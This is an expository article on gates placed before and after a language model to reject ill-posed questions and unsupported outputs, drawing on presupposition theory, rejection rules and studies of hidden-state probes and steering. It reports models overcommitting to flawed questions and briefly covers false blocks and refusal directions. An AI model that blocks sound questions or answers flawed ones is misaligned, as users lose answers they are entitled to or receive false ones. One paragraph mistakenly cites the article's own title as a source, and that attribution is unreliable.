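# Preflight and Postflight Gates for Language-Model Systems: Rejecting Ill-Posed Questions and Inadmissible Outputs

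## What are preflight and postflight gates, and what problem do they solve?

Preflight and postflight gates are two checks that developers put around a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The preflight gate examines a question before the model answers it, and can stop or redirect the question. The postflight gate examines the model's output before anyone receives or acts on it, and can hold it back. Developers need these checks because language models often answer questions that have no answer, and sometimes give wrong answers to good questions.

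The question "When did Marie Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" is ill-posed because it takes a third prize for granted (linguists call such an assumption a presupposition). Curie won two, for physics in 1903 and for chemistry in 1911, so no year is a correct answer. Replacing "third" with "second" makes the question well-posed, with the answer 1911. The two versions differ by one word, so a gate can only tell them apart by using facts about Curie's life. Other questions are ill-posed because they have several correct answers and the context doesn't indicate which one is wanted.

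### The path of a request

A person's request passes through the preflight gate to the model (the generator), and the model's output passes through the postflight gate to the recipient. The survey *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) places output checks before delivery to a user or another application. One of its examples is a check that the output fits the data format the next program expects. An output can pass that check and still be false, so what counts as admissible depends on the conditions the developer has set for release.

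A working preflight gate stops the question about Curie's third Nobel Prize, and the system can tell the person that she won two. If the gate fails, the model may answer "1921". The postflight gate can then search an encyclopedia, find no prize for Curie in that year and withhold the answer. "1911" would be harder to catch because Curie did win a Nobel Prize that year, so a gate that checks only for a source linking Curie, the prize and the year will release the false answer. The model may also reply that Curie won only two prizes, and the postflight gate should release that output even though the question was ill-posed.

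A preflight gate alone would not be enough. The second-prize question is well posed and should pass, so if the model then writes "1903", only a check on the output can catch the mistake.

Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Is Your Automated Software Engineer Trustworthy?*, describe the same layout for systems that repair software. Their "input bouncer" receives a bug report and the unrepaired code. Their "output bouncer" receives both of these and the model's proposed repair. The system can send a vague report back for refinement and try again after a repair is rejected. In BouncerBench, the test set they built for such gates, 650 of 1,699 reports were too vague to act on.

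### What happens inside the model

Given the text so far, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, write this as y ~ M(y | x): the output y is a random draw from a distribution that depends on the prompt x. No step determines whether x has an answer. Training can make "she won only two" a likely continuation of the third-prize question, but a year is also likely because a year usually follows a question that begins with "when".

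To compute these probabilities, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activations, and revises the list layer by layer. Qwen3-4B, a small open model that Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) studied in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per token in each. The hidden state at the last token of the question exists before the model starts writing its answer, so a preflight gate can use it. The gate usually does so with a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to predict some property of the question, such as whether it has an answer, from those numbers. Answer confidence comes from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, so it is available only once the model has begun to write.

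### The two gates as functions

Let x stand for the question together with its context, such as earlier messages and any documents that the answer must rest on. Let y stand for the output. The gates are functions with different inputs:

- pre(x) = 1 if the question may go to the model, and 0 if it may not;
- post(x, y) = 1 if the output may leave the system, and 0 if it may not.

The system delivers y only when pre(x) = 1 and post(x, y) = 1. Otherwise it abstains, which *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, defines as refusing to answer a query. The survey similarly separates an answerability function a(x), which depends on the query alone, from a confidence function c(x, y), which depends on the query and the response. Both take values between 0 and 1. Most real gates also compute a score in this range and use a threshold to turn it into a decision.

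The division between checking before and after a model runs is older than language models. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, distinguish a "separated rejector", which filters cases before a predictor handles them, from a "dependent rejector", which judges a case using the predictor's output. A separated rejector works with any predictor and avoids running it on rejected cases, but it has no information about where the predictor goes wrong. A probe on a language model's hidden states falls between these designs. It runs before any answer exists, but its input comes from inside the model, so it can pick up something about how the model handles the question. However, a probe fits only one model and needs new training for the next.

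### False blocks and false passes

Each gate can fail by stopping a well-posed question or an admissible output (a false block), or by letting through an ill-posed question or an inadmissible output (a false pass).

| | False block | False pass |
|---|---|---|
| Preflight gate | Stops the question about Curie's second prize | Sends the question about her third prize to the model |
| Postflight gate | Holds back "1911" as the date of the second prize | Releases "1921" as the date of the third prize |

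Mistakes at the two gates have different consequences. A false block at the preflight gate denies someone an answer the system could have given, and it is hard to notice afterwards because there is no answer to show that the block was wrong. A false block at the postflight gate also wastes the computation, but it leaves a draft that a reviewer can inspect. A false pass at the preflight gate may waste little more than computation if the postflight gate is good. It does more harm when the model is an agent, a system that takes actions such as sending messages or editing files, because some of those actions may come before any final output. A false pass at the postflight gate lets a bad output reach the recipient without further checks. In software repair, Mathews and Nagappan describe the resulting harm as faulty code, wasted developer time and lost trust.

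Gates also add delay, even when they decide correctly. Kuamr and colleagues estimate that guardrails that use a language model as the judge are typically five to ten times slower than those that use a small classifier.

Unlu (2026), in *Don't Start What You Can't Finish*, measured both errors at the preflight stage, calling them overcommitment (acting when the model should have deferred) and undercommitment (deferring on a request it could have completed). With ordinary instructions and no gate, a leading model overcommitted on 41.7 percent of the 24 requests it should have deferred on, and deferred on none of the 8 it could complete. The sample is tiny, and the model produced its replies in a session that also contained the correct labels, so the percentage doesn't show how often this happens in use. Still, all the errors were false passes, as one would expect of a system that answers by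 default.

For some rules, every gate must either block some permissible outputs or pass some forbidden ones. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that, for a model able to produce any finite string, an error-free gate exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether an output breaks the rule. Where no such algorithm exists, a gate that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. Some rules do have such an algorithm. For example, a program can check whether an output is valid JSON (a common data format). The theorem doesn't give an error rate, so a gate that makes some errors can still be rarely wrong in practice.

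Researchers often measure how well a score detects ill-posed questions by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random ill-posed question as more suspect than a random well-posed one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) compared two kinds of score on CREPE, a collection of real Reddit questions, about a quarter of which rest on a false presupposition. Across five models, classifiers that used answer confidence reached 0.50 to 0.58, close to guessing, while probes on hidden states reached 0.69 to 0.73. The models answered flawed questions about as confidently as sound ones, so a system that checks only confidence will miss many questions like the one about Curie's third prize.

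Coverage is the share of questions, or of correct answers, that pass the gates, which AUROC does not measure. In another of Wagner's tests, on the model Llama-3.1-8B, a policy with separate thresholds for answerability and answer confidence delivered 75 percent of the correct answers, while a single threshold on confidence delivered 31 percent under the same limits on error. This gap probably overstates the advantage of two thresholds, because the unanswerable questions in the test's question set, SelfAware, differ in vocabulary from the answerable ones. A classifier that looked only at which words occurred could distinguish the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.87.

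### Why this is not safety filtering

Many commercial guardrails check whether a text would do harm, which is separate from whether a question has an answer or an output has support. The question about Curie's third prize is harmless but ill-posed. Itai and colleagues use a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock as an example of a harmful instruction. That request is well-posed, since a correct answer exists and the objection is to giving it. Wen and colleagues make this distinction in their notation by representing human values with a function h, separate from answerability and confidence.

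The difference changes what counts as an error. Kuamr and colleagues define a guardrail's missed detections as harmful outputs it accepts, and its false alarms as safe outputs it rejects. They mention factual errors among the faults of language models, but they measure missed detections with attacks, such as disguised requests for harmful content. A filter could pass all of these tests and still release "1921". Someone who attacks a harm filter also wants it to fail, whereas someone who asks about a third Nobel Prize has usually made an honest mistake and would be glad to have it pointed out.

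A model that reliably refuses harmful requests may be much less reliable with flawed ones. In a test by Itai and colleagues, Qwen3-4B without any intervention declined all 128 harmful instructions, but it did not decline all the ambiguous questions (such as the release date of *Casino Royale*, a title shared by more than one film) or all the questions about invented things. For each of these three causes for refusal, the researchers also computed the average difference in hidden states between requests the model should decline and matched requests it should answer. Adding the difference for one cause to the model's activations also changed how often it declined requests of the other kinds. Harm and ill-posedness need separate tests and separate error counts, but a developer who adjusts how a model refuses one should expect some change in how it refuses the other.

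### Older relatives: contracts and rejects

Computer scientists have long described programs by the conditions that must be true before and after they run. *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (Hoare, 1969) uses the notation P{Q}R to mean that if the precondition P is true before program Q starts, the postcondition R will be true when it finishes. *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) uses these conditions to divide responsibility between the calling code and the routine it calls, and gives the example of a courier. The client must supply a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must then deliver it within four hours. If the package is too heavy, the courier doesn't have to deliver it. In software, a broken precondition is a bug in the calling code, while a broken postcondition is a bug in the routine.

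The gates follow this pattern, with well-posedness as the precondition and admissibility as the postcondition, but they differ in two ways. Hoare wanted a proof that R follows from P. Nobody has such a proof for a language model's answers in general, so a system has to check each output, even when the question was sound. Meyer held the caller responsible for the precondition and advised against checking the same condition twice. A person who asks about Curie's third prize cannot take on that responsibility, since people often ask because they don't know the facts. And because either gate can make mistakes, it is worth checking twice whether the third prize existed.

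The other relative comes from machines that read printed characters. C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on rejection, which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*, treats a reject as a decision to withhold recognition and hand the pattern over for a rescan or manual inspection. Chow observed that rejection also throws away some answers that would have been correct, which are false blocks in present terms. The best rule rejects a pattern when the probability of its most likely class falls below 1 − t, where t depends on the costs of an error (We), a reject (Wr) and a correct answer (Wc):

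t = (Wr − Wc) / (We − Wc)

If the penalty is 10 for an error, 1 for a reject and 0 for a correct answer, then t is 0.1, and the machine should answer only when it estimates at least a 90 percent chance of being correct.

Chow's rule is more a precursor of the postflight gate than of the preflight gate. It assumes that every pattern belongs to one of the available classes, so the class probabilities add up to one. If we apply it to the third-prize question with years as the classes, 1911 may well get a much higher probability than any other year. The rule would then accept 1911, because it doesn't allow for every year being wrong.

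### Names in use today

"Preflight" and "postflight" are not settled terms. Unlu uses "Preflight Support Check" for a prompt that makes a model answer four yes-or-no questions about a request before acting on it, including whether the user's intent is clear and whether the evidence is sufficient. Developers also speak of bouncers, guardrails, validators and abstention policies. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails software, describes "input rails" before the model and "output rails" after it, as well as rails for retrieved documents, conversation flow and tool use. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes the same sequence in a product, where the user's message goes through the input rails, the model generates a response, and the output rails validate it before the user sees it.

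NVIDIA lists content safety, detecting attempts to break the model's rules, topic control and masking personal data as common uses of input rails. It lists fact checking only for output rails. Widely available software therefore already has a place for a preflight gate, but the listed uses do not include checking whether a question has an answer.

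## What makes a question ill-posed?

To check whether a question has an answer, a gate needs a definition of well-posedness. The best-known one comes from mathematics. In 1902 Jacques Hadamard called a problem well-posed if it meets three conditions:

- a solution exists;
- the solution is unique;
- the solution depends continuously on the data, so that a small change in the data changes it only a little.

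MacTutor, an online history of mathematics, traces the idea to an 1898 memoir by Hadamard. Heat flow in a metal bar illustrates the conditions. Given the current temperature along the bar and the boundary conditions at its ends, the heat equation has exactly one solution for later times, and a small measurement error causes only a small error later. Calculating yesterday's temperatures from today's fails the third condition. Heat flow smooths out differences, so very different pasts lead to almost the same present, and a tiny measurement error can greatly change the calculated past.

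The first two conditions carry over to ordinary questions. The *TIPS* paper (Jiang, Tang et al., 2026), which presents a method for detecting ill-posed questions from a model's hidden states, cites Hadamard and describes such questions as having no valid answer or several plausible ones. The question about Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize fails the first condition. "How many universities are located in Cambridge?" fails the second unless the context shows whether the person means Cambridge, England, or Cambridge, Massachusetts.

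Uniqueness should apply to the request, however, not the answer. "Name a prime number below 10" has four correct answers, and any of them will do. The Cambridge question is different because a number that is correct for one city may be wrong for the other. Wiśniewski (2015), in *Semantics of Questions*, points out that even "Who likes Mary?" can be a request for everyone who likes her or for at least one person who does. "John likes Mary" fully answers only the second request.

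Continuity doesn't carry over, because the Curie question is well-posed with the answer 1911, but changing "second" to "third" leaves it with no answer. A closer counterpart would require the answer to stay the same when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. The correct answer always does, so this requirement tests the system that answers rather than the question.

### Questions as sets of possible answers

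Many logicians make "an answer exists" precise by identifying a question with the set of its possible answers, an approach described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Questions*. A direct answer, in the words of the logicians Nuel Belnap and Thomas Steel, "completely, but just completely, answers the question", but it doesn't have to be true. "Jimmy Carter was the President of the USA in 1978" and the same sentence about Gerald Ford are both direct answers to the question of who was president that year, though only the first is correct. "Someone over three inches tall was the President" is true, but most theorists don't count it as an answer.

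Belnap and Steel define a question's presupposition as any statement that must be true for the question to have a true direct answer. Let D(Q) = {a₁, a₂, …} be the set of direct answers to a question Q. The strongest presupposition of Q is then

a₁ or a₂ or a₃ or …

Q presupposes that at least one of its direct answers is true, and everything else it presupposes follows from this. The question about 1978 presupposes that the United States had exactly one president that year. Every direct answer to the third-prize question has the form "Curie won her third Nobel Prize in year n", which implies that she won a third prize, so none of them is true. "She won only two" is a corrective answer because it denies the presupposition, and most theorists leave it out of D(Q).

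A gate can often check a question's presupposition without knowing the answer. Someone who has forgotten who was president in 1978 still knows that somebody was. The wording also helps identify presuppositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) lists many expressions that carry them, including "stop", "know", "before" and "the". "Has China stopped stockpiling metals?" presupposes that China used to stockpile them. Presuppositions usually remain when a statement is turned into a question or a denial. "Is it the knave that stole the tarts?" and "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts" both presuppose that somebody stole them. A program can use these patterns to list a question's presuppositions, but it needs facts to determine which are false.

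Deciding what belongs in D(Q) is harder. Wiśniewski explains that theorists disagree about whether "Nobody likes Mary" is a direct answer to "Who likes Mary?" or a corrective one. If it is corrective, the question is ill-posed whenever nobody likes her. In Jeroen Groenendijk and Martin Stokhof's 1984 theory, the answers are complete lists (nobody, only John, only John and Helen, and so on), and exactly one is true in any situation.

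Developers of gates face the same choice. If an office manager asks "Which employees haven't filed their expenses?", "none" is an ordinary and welcome answer, so the gate should pass the question. But if someone asks "Which of Marie Curie's three Nobel Prizes was for medicine?", answering "none" would leave them believing that she won three, when she won two.

### Russell and Strawson on failed presuppositions

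Philosophers disagree about whether a sentence with a failed presupposition is false. Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, analysed "the present King of France is bald" as a claim that there is one and only one King of France and that he is bald. In symbols, with K for being King of France and B for being bald:

∃x (K(x) ∧ ∀y (K(y) → y = x) ∧ B(x))

France had no king in 1905, so Russell called "The King of France is bald" "plainly false". On his analysis, "The King of France is not bald" is also false if it means that there is a king and he has hair, but true if it only denies that there is a bald king.

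Strawson (1950), in *On referring*, argued that someone who uses the phrase "the King of France" takes the king's existence for granted rather than asserting it. If there is no king, the statement is neither true nor false. On the corresponding definition, one sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false.

Strawson's account doesn't fit every case. Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, discusses Strawson's own 1954 example of a seller who tells a buyer that the neighbouring lodger has bid double the buyer's price, although no such lodger exists. The buyer can correctly reply "That's false". In *Identifying reference and truth-values*, Strawson (1964) accepted that only some failures of this kind leave a sentence without a truth value. Russell called the use of "false" in such cases "purely a verbal question" (quoted in Tensmeyer,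 *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*).

A gate can ignore the dispute between Russell and Strawson for most questions that begin with "who", "when" or "which". For example, "When did Curie win her third Nobel Prize?" has no correct answer on either view. An answer such as "Curie won her third Nobel Prize in 1921" is false on Russell's view and has no truth value on Strawson's.

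The dispute does affect yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Marie Curie share her third Nobel Prize?" On Russell's analysis, "no" can be true because there was no such prize to share, so the question would be well-posed and the gate would pass it. On Strawson's view, neither answer is true, so the gate should stop it. Strawson's treatment is safer even for a developer who agrees with Russell about truth, because a person who hears "no" will conclude that Curie won a third prize alone. Duží and Číhalová similarly conclude in *Questions, Answers and Presuppositions* that when the presupposition is untrue, an adequate complete answer is its negation, which here would be "She didn't win a third prize".

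A postflight gate also has to account for statements that are neither true nor false. A gate that blocks only statements it can show to be false will release "1921" if its fact checker follows Strawson. If it instead releases only statements it can show to be true, it will hold "1921" back on both views.

### The kinds of ill-posed question

The first kind is the false presupposition, as in the third-prize question, which a gate needs outside facts to recognise.

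A question is ill-posed if its conditions contradict each other, because nothing can satisfy them. Wiśniewski gives the example "Which natural number is smaller than itself?" A more ordinary example is a request for a train that leaves London after 9:00 and reaches Edinburgh before 8:00 the same morning. This request also has a false presupposition, that such a train exists, but a gate can detect the contradiction from the question alone, without checking a timetable.

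An ambiguous question contains an expression, such as "Cambridge", whose different meanings lead to different answers. A question with a missing condition has clear words but leaves out something the answer depends on, such as the year in "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" The two categories overlap, because a question about Cambridge can also be described as missing a country. The difference rarely matters when deciding whether to stop a question, but it can help in choosing what to ask the person.

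Some questions have a correct answer that nobody can know. There was an exact number of birds in the air over Paris at noon on 1 May 1700, so a question about that number meets Hadamard's first two conditions, but no surviving evidence can establish the answer. Strictly speaking, the question is well-posed but unanswerable. A gate can still treat it like an ill-posed question, because any exact figure the model gave would be a guess.

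### The classes in CLAMBER

Dataset builders classify ill-posed questions differently. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) collects about 12,000 requests and labels each as ambiguous or not, using "ambiguous" for almost every kind of flaw. It divides the flaws into eight classes in three groups. The first two classes below concern conflicts with what the model knows, the next two concern language, and the last four concern details the answer needs.

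| CLAMBER class | Example | Ambiguous requests | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | The price of a "Samsung Chromecast" | 684 | False presupposition, if the thing doesn't exist |
| Contradiction | Applying a rule that the given examples leave open | 600 | Missing condition |
| Lexical | "The source of Nile" (the river's origin or a board game) | 815 | Ambiguity |
| Semantic | "When did he land on the moon?" | 400 | Ambiguity |
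| Whom | Gifts for my mother | 762 | Missing condition |
| When | Argentina's goals in the World Cup | 779 | Missing condition |
| Where | How to reach New York | 487 | Missing condition |
| What | Who played Thanos in *Guardians of the Galaxy* | 1,255 | Missing condition or ambiguity |

The "Contradiction" class has a misleading name. In its main example, the model must write X if a sentence contains something from a hidden category and Y if it doesn't. A critic in a restaurant gets X, and a butterfly in a river gets Y. The model must then label a boar in a theatre. If the hidden category is humans, the answer is Y, and if it is indoor places, the answer is X. The request contains no contradiction, but it fits both rules, so it fails uniqueness rather than existence.

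The last four classes account for 3,283 of the 5,782 ambiguous requests, or 57 percent. CLAMBER has no class for false presuppositions about familiar people and things, or for questions whose answers nobody can know. A gate trained only on this dataset would therefore have few examples like the question about Curie's third prize, and could score well on CLAMBER but be unable to reject that question.

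### When readers cannot agree on the question

*No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed* (Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) studies how people interpret real questions on Reddit. It calls a question poorly posed if someone who has thought about what the asker wants still cannot find a dominant interpretation. One user asked, "Are chiropractors considered doctors?" The reply discussed their training and use of the title, but the asker had wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines.

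"Preflight and Postflight Gates for Language-Model Systems" bases its definition on resolution conditions, the information that would settle a question. A person can know these conditions without knowing the answer. For example, someone who doesn't know when a train leaves still knows that a time of day would settle the question. But when someone asks "Can literature not be about humans?", it isn't clear whether they want a definition of literature or examples of novels about animals.

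The researchers turned this definition into a measurement on 500 questions. Two language models listed possible interpretations of each question, about nine on average after the removal of duplicates. A third model identified which interpretations each Reddit reply addressed, and replies with more upvotes counted for more. The researchers converted the totals into probabilities p₁, …, pₙ and calculated their entropy:

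H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Entropy is close to zero when the replies concentrate on one interpretation, and reaches its maximum, log n, when they are spread equally over all n interpretations. For "What's with all the stop signs in the US?", one of eight interpretations received 98 percent of the weight, so the entropy is about 0.1 with natural logarithms. For the question about literature, five interpretations received 17 percent each and two received 6 percent each, so the entropy is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 1.95 for seven interpretations.

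As a check, two people who saw only the questions and the interpretations rated how likely each interpretation was. Their ratings were also more spread out for the 50 questions with the highest entropy than for the 50 with the lowest. The individual steps are noisier. Reviewers judged only 76 of 100 sampled interpretations to be reasonable readings of the question.

Entropy measures failures of uniqueness but not of existence. Almost everyone would interpret the third-prize question the same way, so its entropy would be low even though it has no correct answer. A gate therefore also needs Belnap and Steel's test.

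Poorly posed questions can also lead to useful answers. Askers were more likely to reply that an answer had met their need when the question had high entropy, because such answers often contained more information or something the asker hadn't considered. One person who asked about the resting position of the tongue learned that it is related to a speaker's native language. Language models' answers covered about 77 percent of the interpretations on average, compared with 44 percent for answers from individual people. A gate that stopped every high-entropy question would prevent many of these answers.

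### Hard, unfamiliar and contested questions

A hard question can be well-posed. Asking for the prime factors of a 300-digit number is well-posed because the number has exactly one set of them, even if no computer can find them in a reasonable time. A more capable model may answer a hard question that an earlier one could not, but no improvement will let a model correctly give the year of Marie Curie's third Nobel Prize, because she won only two.

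Whether an entity is unfamiliar depends on the model, not the question. Zhang and colleagues invented the entities in CLAMBER's "Unfamiliar" class by altering real ones, so that no model would know them. Questions that treat these invented entities as real have false presuppositions. A phone that went on sale last week may be just as unfamiliar to a model trained last year, but a web search can find its price. A gate that treats unfamiliar names as a sign of ill-posedness will wrongly block many questions about recent events.

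Questions of opinion need not be ill-posed either. No fact settles whether Curie was a greater scientist than Einstein, but someone who asks clearly wants a judgement with reasons. Srikanth and colleagues count a subjective question as well-posed if it is clear what information an answer should include, whether or not the asker would agree with the answer. They also count the question of whether a US president can pardon themselves after a conviction as well-posed, though lawyers disagree on the answer. A developer may still want a system to stay out of such disputes, but that is a decision about the product's purpose.

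### Borderline cases

Some false premises are so easy to correct that the question still has a useful answer. Yablo discusses another of Strawson's examples, "The United States Chamber of Deputies contains representatives of two major parties". No American body has that name, but the speaker obviously means the House of Representatives. Strawson was inclined to say the speaker had said something true. Yablo calls a presupposition failure non-catastrophic when the sentence still makes a claim that we can judge true or false.

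Questions can survive a mistake in the same way. If someone asks how many voting members the US Chamber of Deputies has, a system can correct the name and answer 435. The mistake about Curie's third prize is just as easy to correct, but after the correction there is no date to give. Whether a question is ill-posed depends on whether it still has an answer once the mistake is corrected, not on how obvious the mistake is.

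Other questions have a sensible default reading. By convention, "the square root of 9" means 3, although −3 also gives 9 when squared. Sometimes the choice of reading doesn't affect the answer. For example, the answer to "Is the square root of 9 odd?" is yes for either root, since 3 and −3 are both odd.

A missing detail can also have an obvious default. In *Frontier LLMs Refuse Too Little, or RLHF Considered Harmful*, Igor Rivin describes a mathematics problem that gives the equation dY/dz = AY, followed by "where" and a large matrix, with "A =" accidentally left out. Rivin thinks the matrix is very probably A, but argues that a careful reader should ask, since it might be log A or A². By Srikanth and colleagues' definition, the problem is well-posed because one interpretation dominates. A model that answers should still state its assumption so that the reader can notice if it is wrong.

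Rivin's other example is harder to judge. It concerns a space of "stable pairs" on a curve, and asks for the dimension of a fibre (the set of points that a map sends to one place) of "the natural projection" to a second space. Rivin lists four gaps:

- "stable pairs" has at least three definitions that are not equivalent;
- the prompt never constructs the projection;
- it doesn't state the base field, the number system in use;
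- it doesn't state the curve's genus, roughly its number of holes.

Rivin gave the prompt to nine models. Eight listed defects like these and asked for clarification. The ninth, a leading model set to its highest reasoning effort, called the problem well-posed and answered it.

A gap makes a question ill-posed only if different ways of filling it lead to different answers. The prompt describes each pair as a map from a standard object of rank r to another object of rank r, where the map falls short of covering its target by an amount ℓ. If we take that description as the definition and let the projection record where on the curve the shortfall occurs, every fibre has dimension ℓ(r − 1), whatever the genus or the base field. Those two of the four gaps therefore make no difference. The other two, the definition of stability and the choice of projection, still could, because a stricter definition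 may exclude some pairs and another projection may have different fibres. Whether the prompt is ill-posed depends on whether specialists would agree on those two points. Eight models asking for clarification is only weak evidence that specialists would disagree.

The same caution applies to Rivin's larger test. An automatic checker examined nearly 200 problems from a commercial benchmark of research mathematics and flagged more than half as not well-posed. About a third of the flagged problems lacked a necessary symbol or piece of data, and another half had less clear-cut faults, such as ambiguous conventions. Rivin, who helped build a tool for this kind of checking, presents the numbers as preliminary. The clearest cases make up roughly a sixth of the benchmark. Whether the others count as ill-posed depends on how explicit a problem must be.

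### The objection that every question is underspecified

A strict enough checker can find a gap in almost any question. "When did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" doesn't specify whether the asker wants a year or a day, or whether "win" refers to the announcement or the ceremony. If every gap made a question ill-posed, a gate would block nearly every question. One could therefore object that whether a question is ill-posed depends on its context and the asker's purpose, not on the question itself.

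This is largely correct for ambiguity and missing conditions, which is why the input to a preflight gate has to include the context as well as the words. Srikanth and colleagues give the example "How do you do happy hour?" On a general forum, it could be about drinks, bar promotions or hosting a party. On a forum about alcoholism, it probably asks how to get through a happy hour without drinking, and on one for international students, it probably asks about etiquette. In their view, a question is poorly posed when the listener has no reason to favour any particular interpretation, not merely when the listener has to work out what the asker wants.

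The user's purpose determines which of the remaining differences matter. "1911" is enough for someone doing a quiz, but not for a historian reconstructing Curie's diary. CLAMBER's request for gift ideas doesn't describe the mother's tastes, yet many people would be happy with a varied list, whereas directions to New York from the wrong city are useless. A gate trained on CLAMBER's label for the gift request might therefore block a request that most people would expect a system to answer.

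We can make the role of purpose explicit. Let pᵢ be the probability of interpretation i in the given context, and let uᵢ(y) be 1 if answer y would serve the person's purpose under that interpretation, and 0 if it wouldn't. The chance that y serves the person is

S(y) = Σ pᵢ uᵢ(y)

If the two Cambridges are equally likely and have different numbers of universities, a single number can score at most 0.5. For the quiz player, "1911" scores close to 1 because it works under almost every interpretation. A developer can require a higher score where mistakes could cause serious harm, for example when someone asks for the maximum dose of a medicine without giving the patient's age. The boundary then varies between uses but is no longer arbitrary within each one.

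Purpose matters much less when a question has a false presupposition. Neither the quiz player nor the historian can get a date for Curie's third Nobel Prize, because she won only two. But context can still matter. If the conversation is about a novel in which Curie wins three, the question may have a correct answer, and a gate that checks it only against an encyclopedia will block it by mistake.

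## Why do language models answer questions they can recognise as flawed?

A language model can often explain what is wrong with a question when asked to look for a problem, yet still answer the same question when not asked to look. *Bridging the Know-Act Gap via Task-Level Autoregressive Reasoning* (Ahn, Kamoi and colleagues, 2026) calls this the know-act gap. One of its examples describes a classifier with 95 percent accuracy, 90 percent precision and 85 percent recall on balanced data, and asks for the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall. GPT-4 applied the formula and answered 0.874. When asked whether the question had a problem, GPT-4 correctly replied that the three figures cannot all be true. On balanced data, this precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 88 percent.

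A preflight gate is easier to build if the model already recognises most flaws in questions, because the gate only has to get the model to point them out before it answers. Otherwise, the gate needs facts from somewhere else.

### Asking about a flaw and simply answering

Ahn and colleagues collected flawed science questions from about 100 students, and two annotators judged each one independently. The test used 1,000 questions that both considered unsolvable or ill-posed. Each model received every question in three forms: a plain request for an answer, the same request with a line asking it to state anything that prevents a valid answer, and a request to say whether the question has such an issue. The table shows the percentage of questions for which each model pointed out the flaw.

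| Model | Plain request | Request with a hint | Asked whether flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8 | 40.1 | 95.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0 | 24.5 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 34.9 | 48.6 | 88.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2 | 27.8 | 75.2 |

Allowing a model to object reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The researchers also read 646 pairs of GPT-4 responses in which the model had identified a flaw when asked about it but not when answering the question. In about 35 percent of the pairs, GPT-4 did the arithmetic without checking whether the situation was possible. In one question, for example, Jake takes 561 club cards from a collection of 543 and returns 111, and GPT-4 answered 93. In about 25 percent, it answered a sound part of the question and ignored the rest, and in about 12 percent it offered something that sounded useful instead of saying that the question made no sense. These patterns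 don't establish why GPT-4 answered as it did. Some of the partly answered questions may not need to be blocked. One wrongly equates quenching with tempering, but its question about how enthalpy applies to metallurgy can be answered once that mistake is corrected.

The last column of the table is hard to interpret because every test question was flawed. A model that flagged every question would score 100 percent, and the figures include no false-alarm rate for sound questions. Wagner's test on Reddit questions included sound ones, and asking models directly whether a question was sound worked poorly there. Qwen2.5-7B gave sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and questions with false presuppositions 0.84. Across five models, the AUROC of this check ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, below the range for probes on hidden states.

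Differences in the kind of flaw probably explain much of the disagreement. Only about 12 percent of the questions Ahn and colleagues collected contain incorrect information. The rest contradict themselves, leave something out or make no sense, flaws that a careful reader can often detect from the question alone. The Reddit questions rest on false beliefs their askers held, and a model may make the same mistake. The evidence for the know-act gap is therefore strongest for flaws that are visible in the question.

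### Impossibility in the hidden state

Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, looked inside models for signs that they recognise a flawed question before they write anything. They paired mathematics and code questions that a formal rule makes impossible to answer with similar answerable ones. For example, cot(−540°) is undefined because it requires division by zero, and the Python expression `(1).startswith("1")` causes an error because numbers have no such method. Models still gave answers such as 0 and True.

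For each model, the researchers took the hidden states for both kinds of prompt and removed the main patterns of variation among the answerable ones, such as topic and format. They then computed a direction from what remained:

d = (average for impossible prompts) − (average for answerable prompts)

A prompt's score is the degree to which its hidden state points along the direction d. Before the model generated the first word of its answer, this score already separated impossible prompts from answerable ones, with an average AUROC of 0.939 across 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters.

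Du and Hu computed a second direction from harmful and harmless prompts. Earlier research had found that such a direction controls whether a model refuses harmful requests. It was nearly at right angles to the direction that signals an impossible question, with an average cosine of 0.087, or about 85 degrees. The mechanism that makes a model refuse a harmful request therefore barely responds to the signal that a question is impossible.

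This result depends partly on the measurement. Without the step that removes topic and format, the average cosine was 0.240, and it reached 0.781 in one case. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the finding rules out only one route from recognition to abstention. Models sometimes object that an expression is invalid, but almost never in the standard language of refusal. A direction computed from those objections had a cosine of 0.40 with d and only 0.08 with the safety direction.

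To test whether d affects behaviour, Du and Hu added it to or subtracted it from the hidden states while the model was writing, which is called steering, and compared the effect with that of a random direction. In Mistral-7B, adding d on answerable prompts made the model wrongly treat them as invalid more often, by 33 percentage points in mathematics and 35 in code. Subtracting d on impossible prompts reduced the rate of correct objections by 38 and 44 points respectively. Adding and subtracting d also had these effects for code in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-14B, but steering failed for mathematics in Qwen3-14B.

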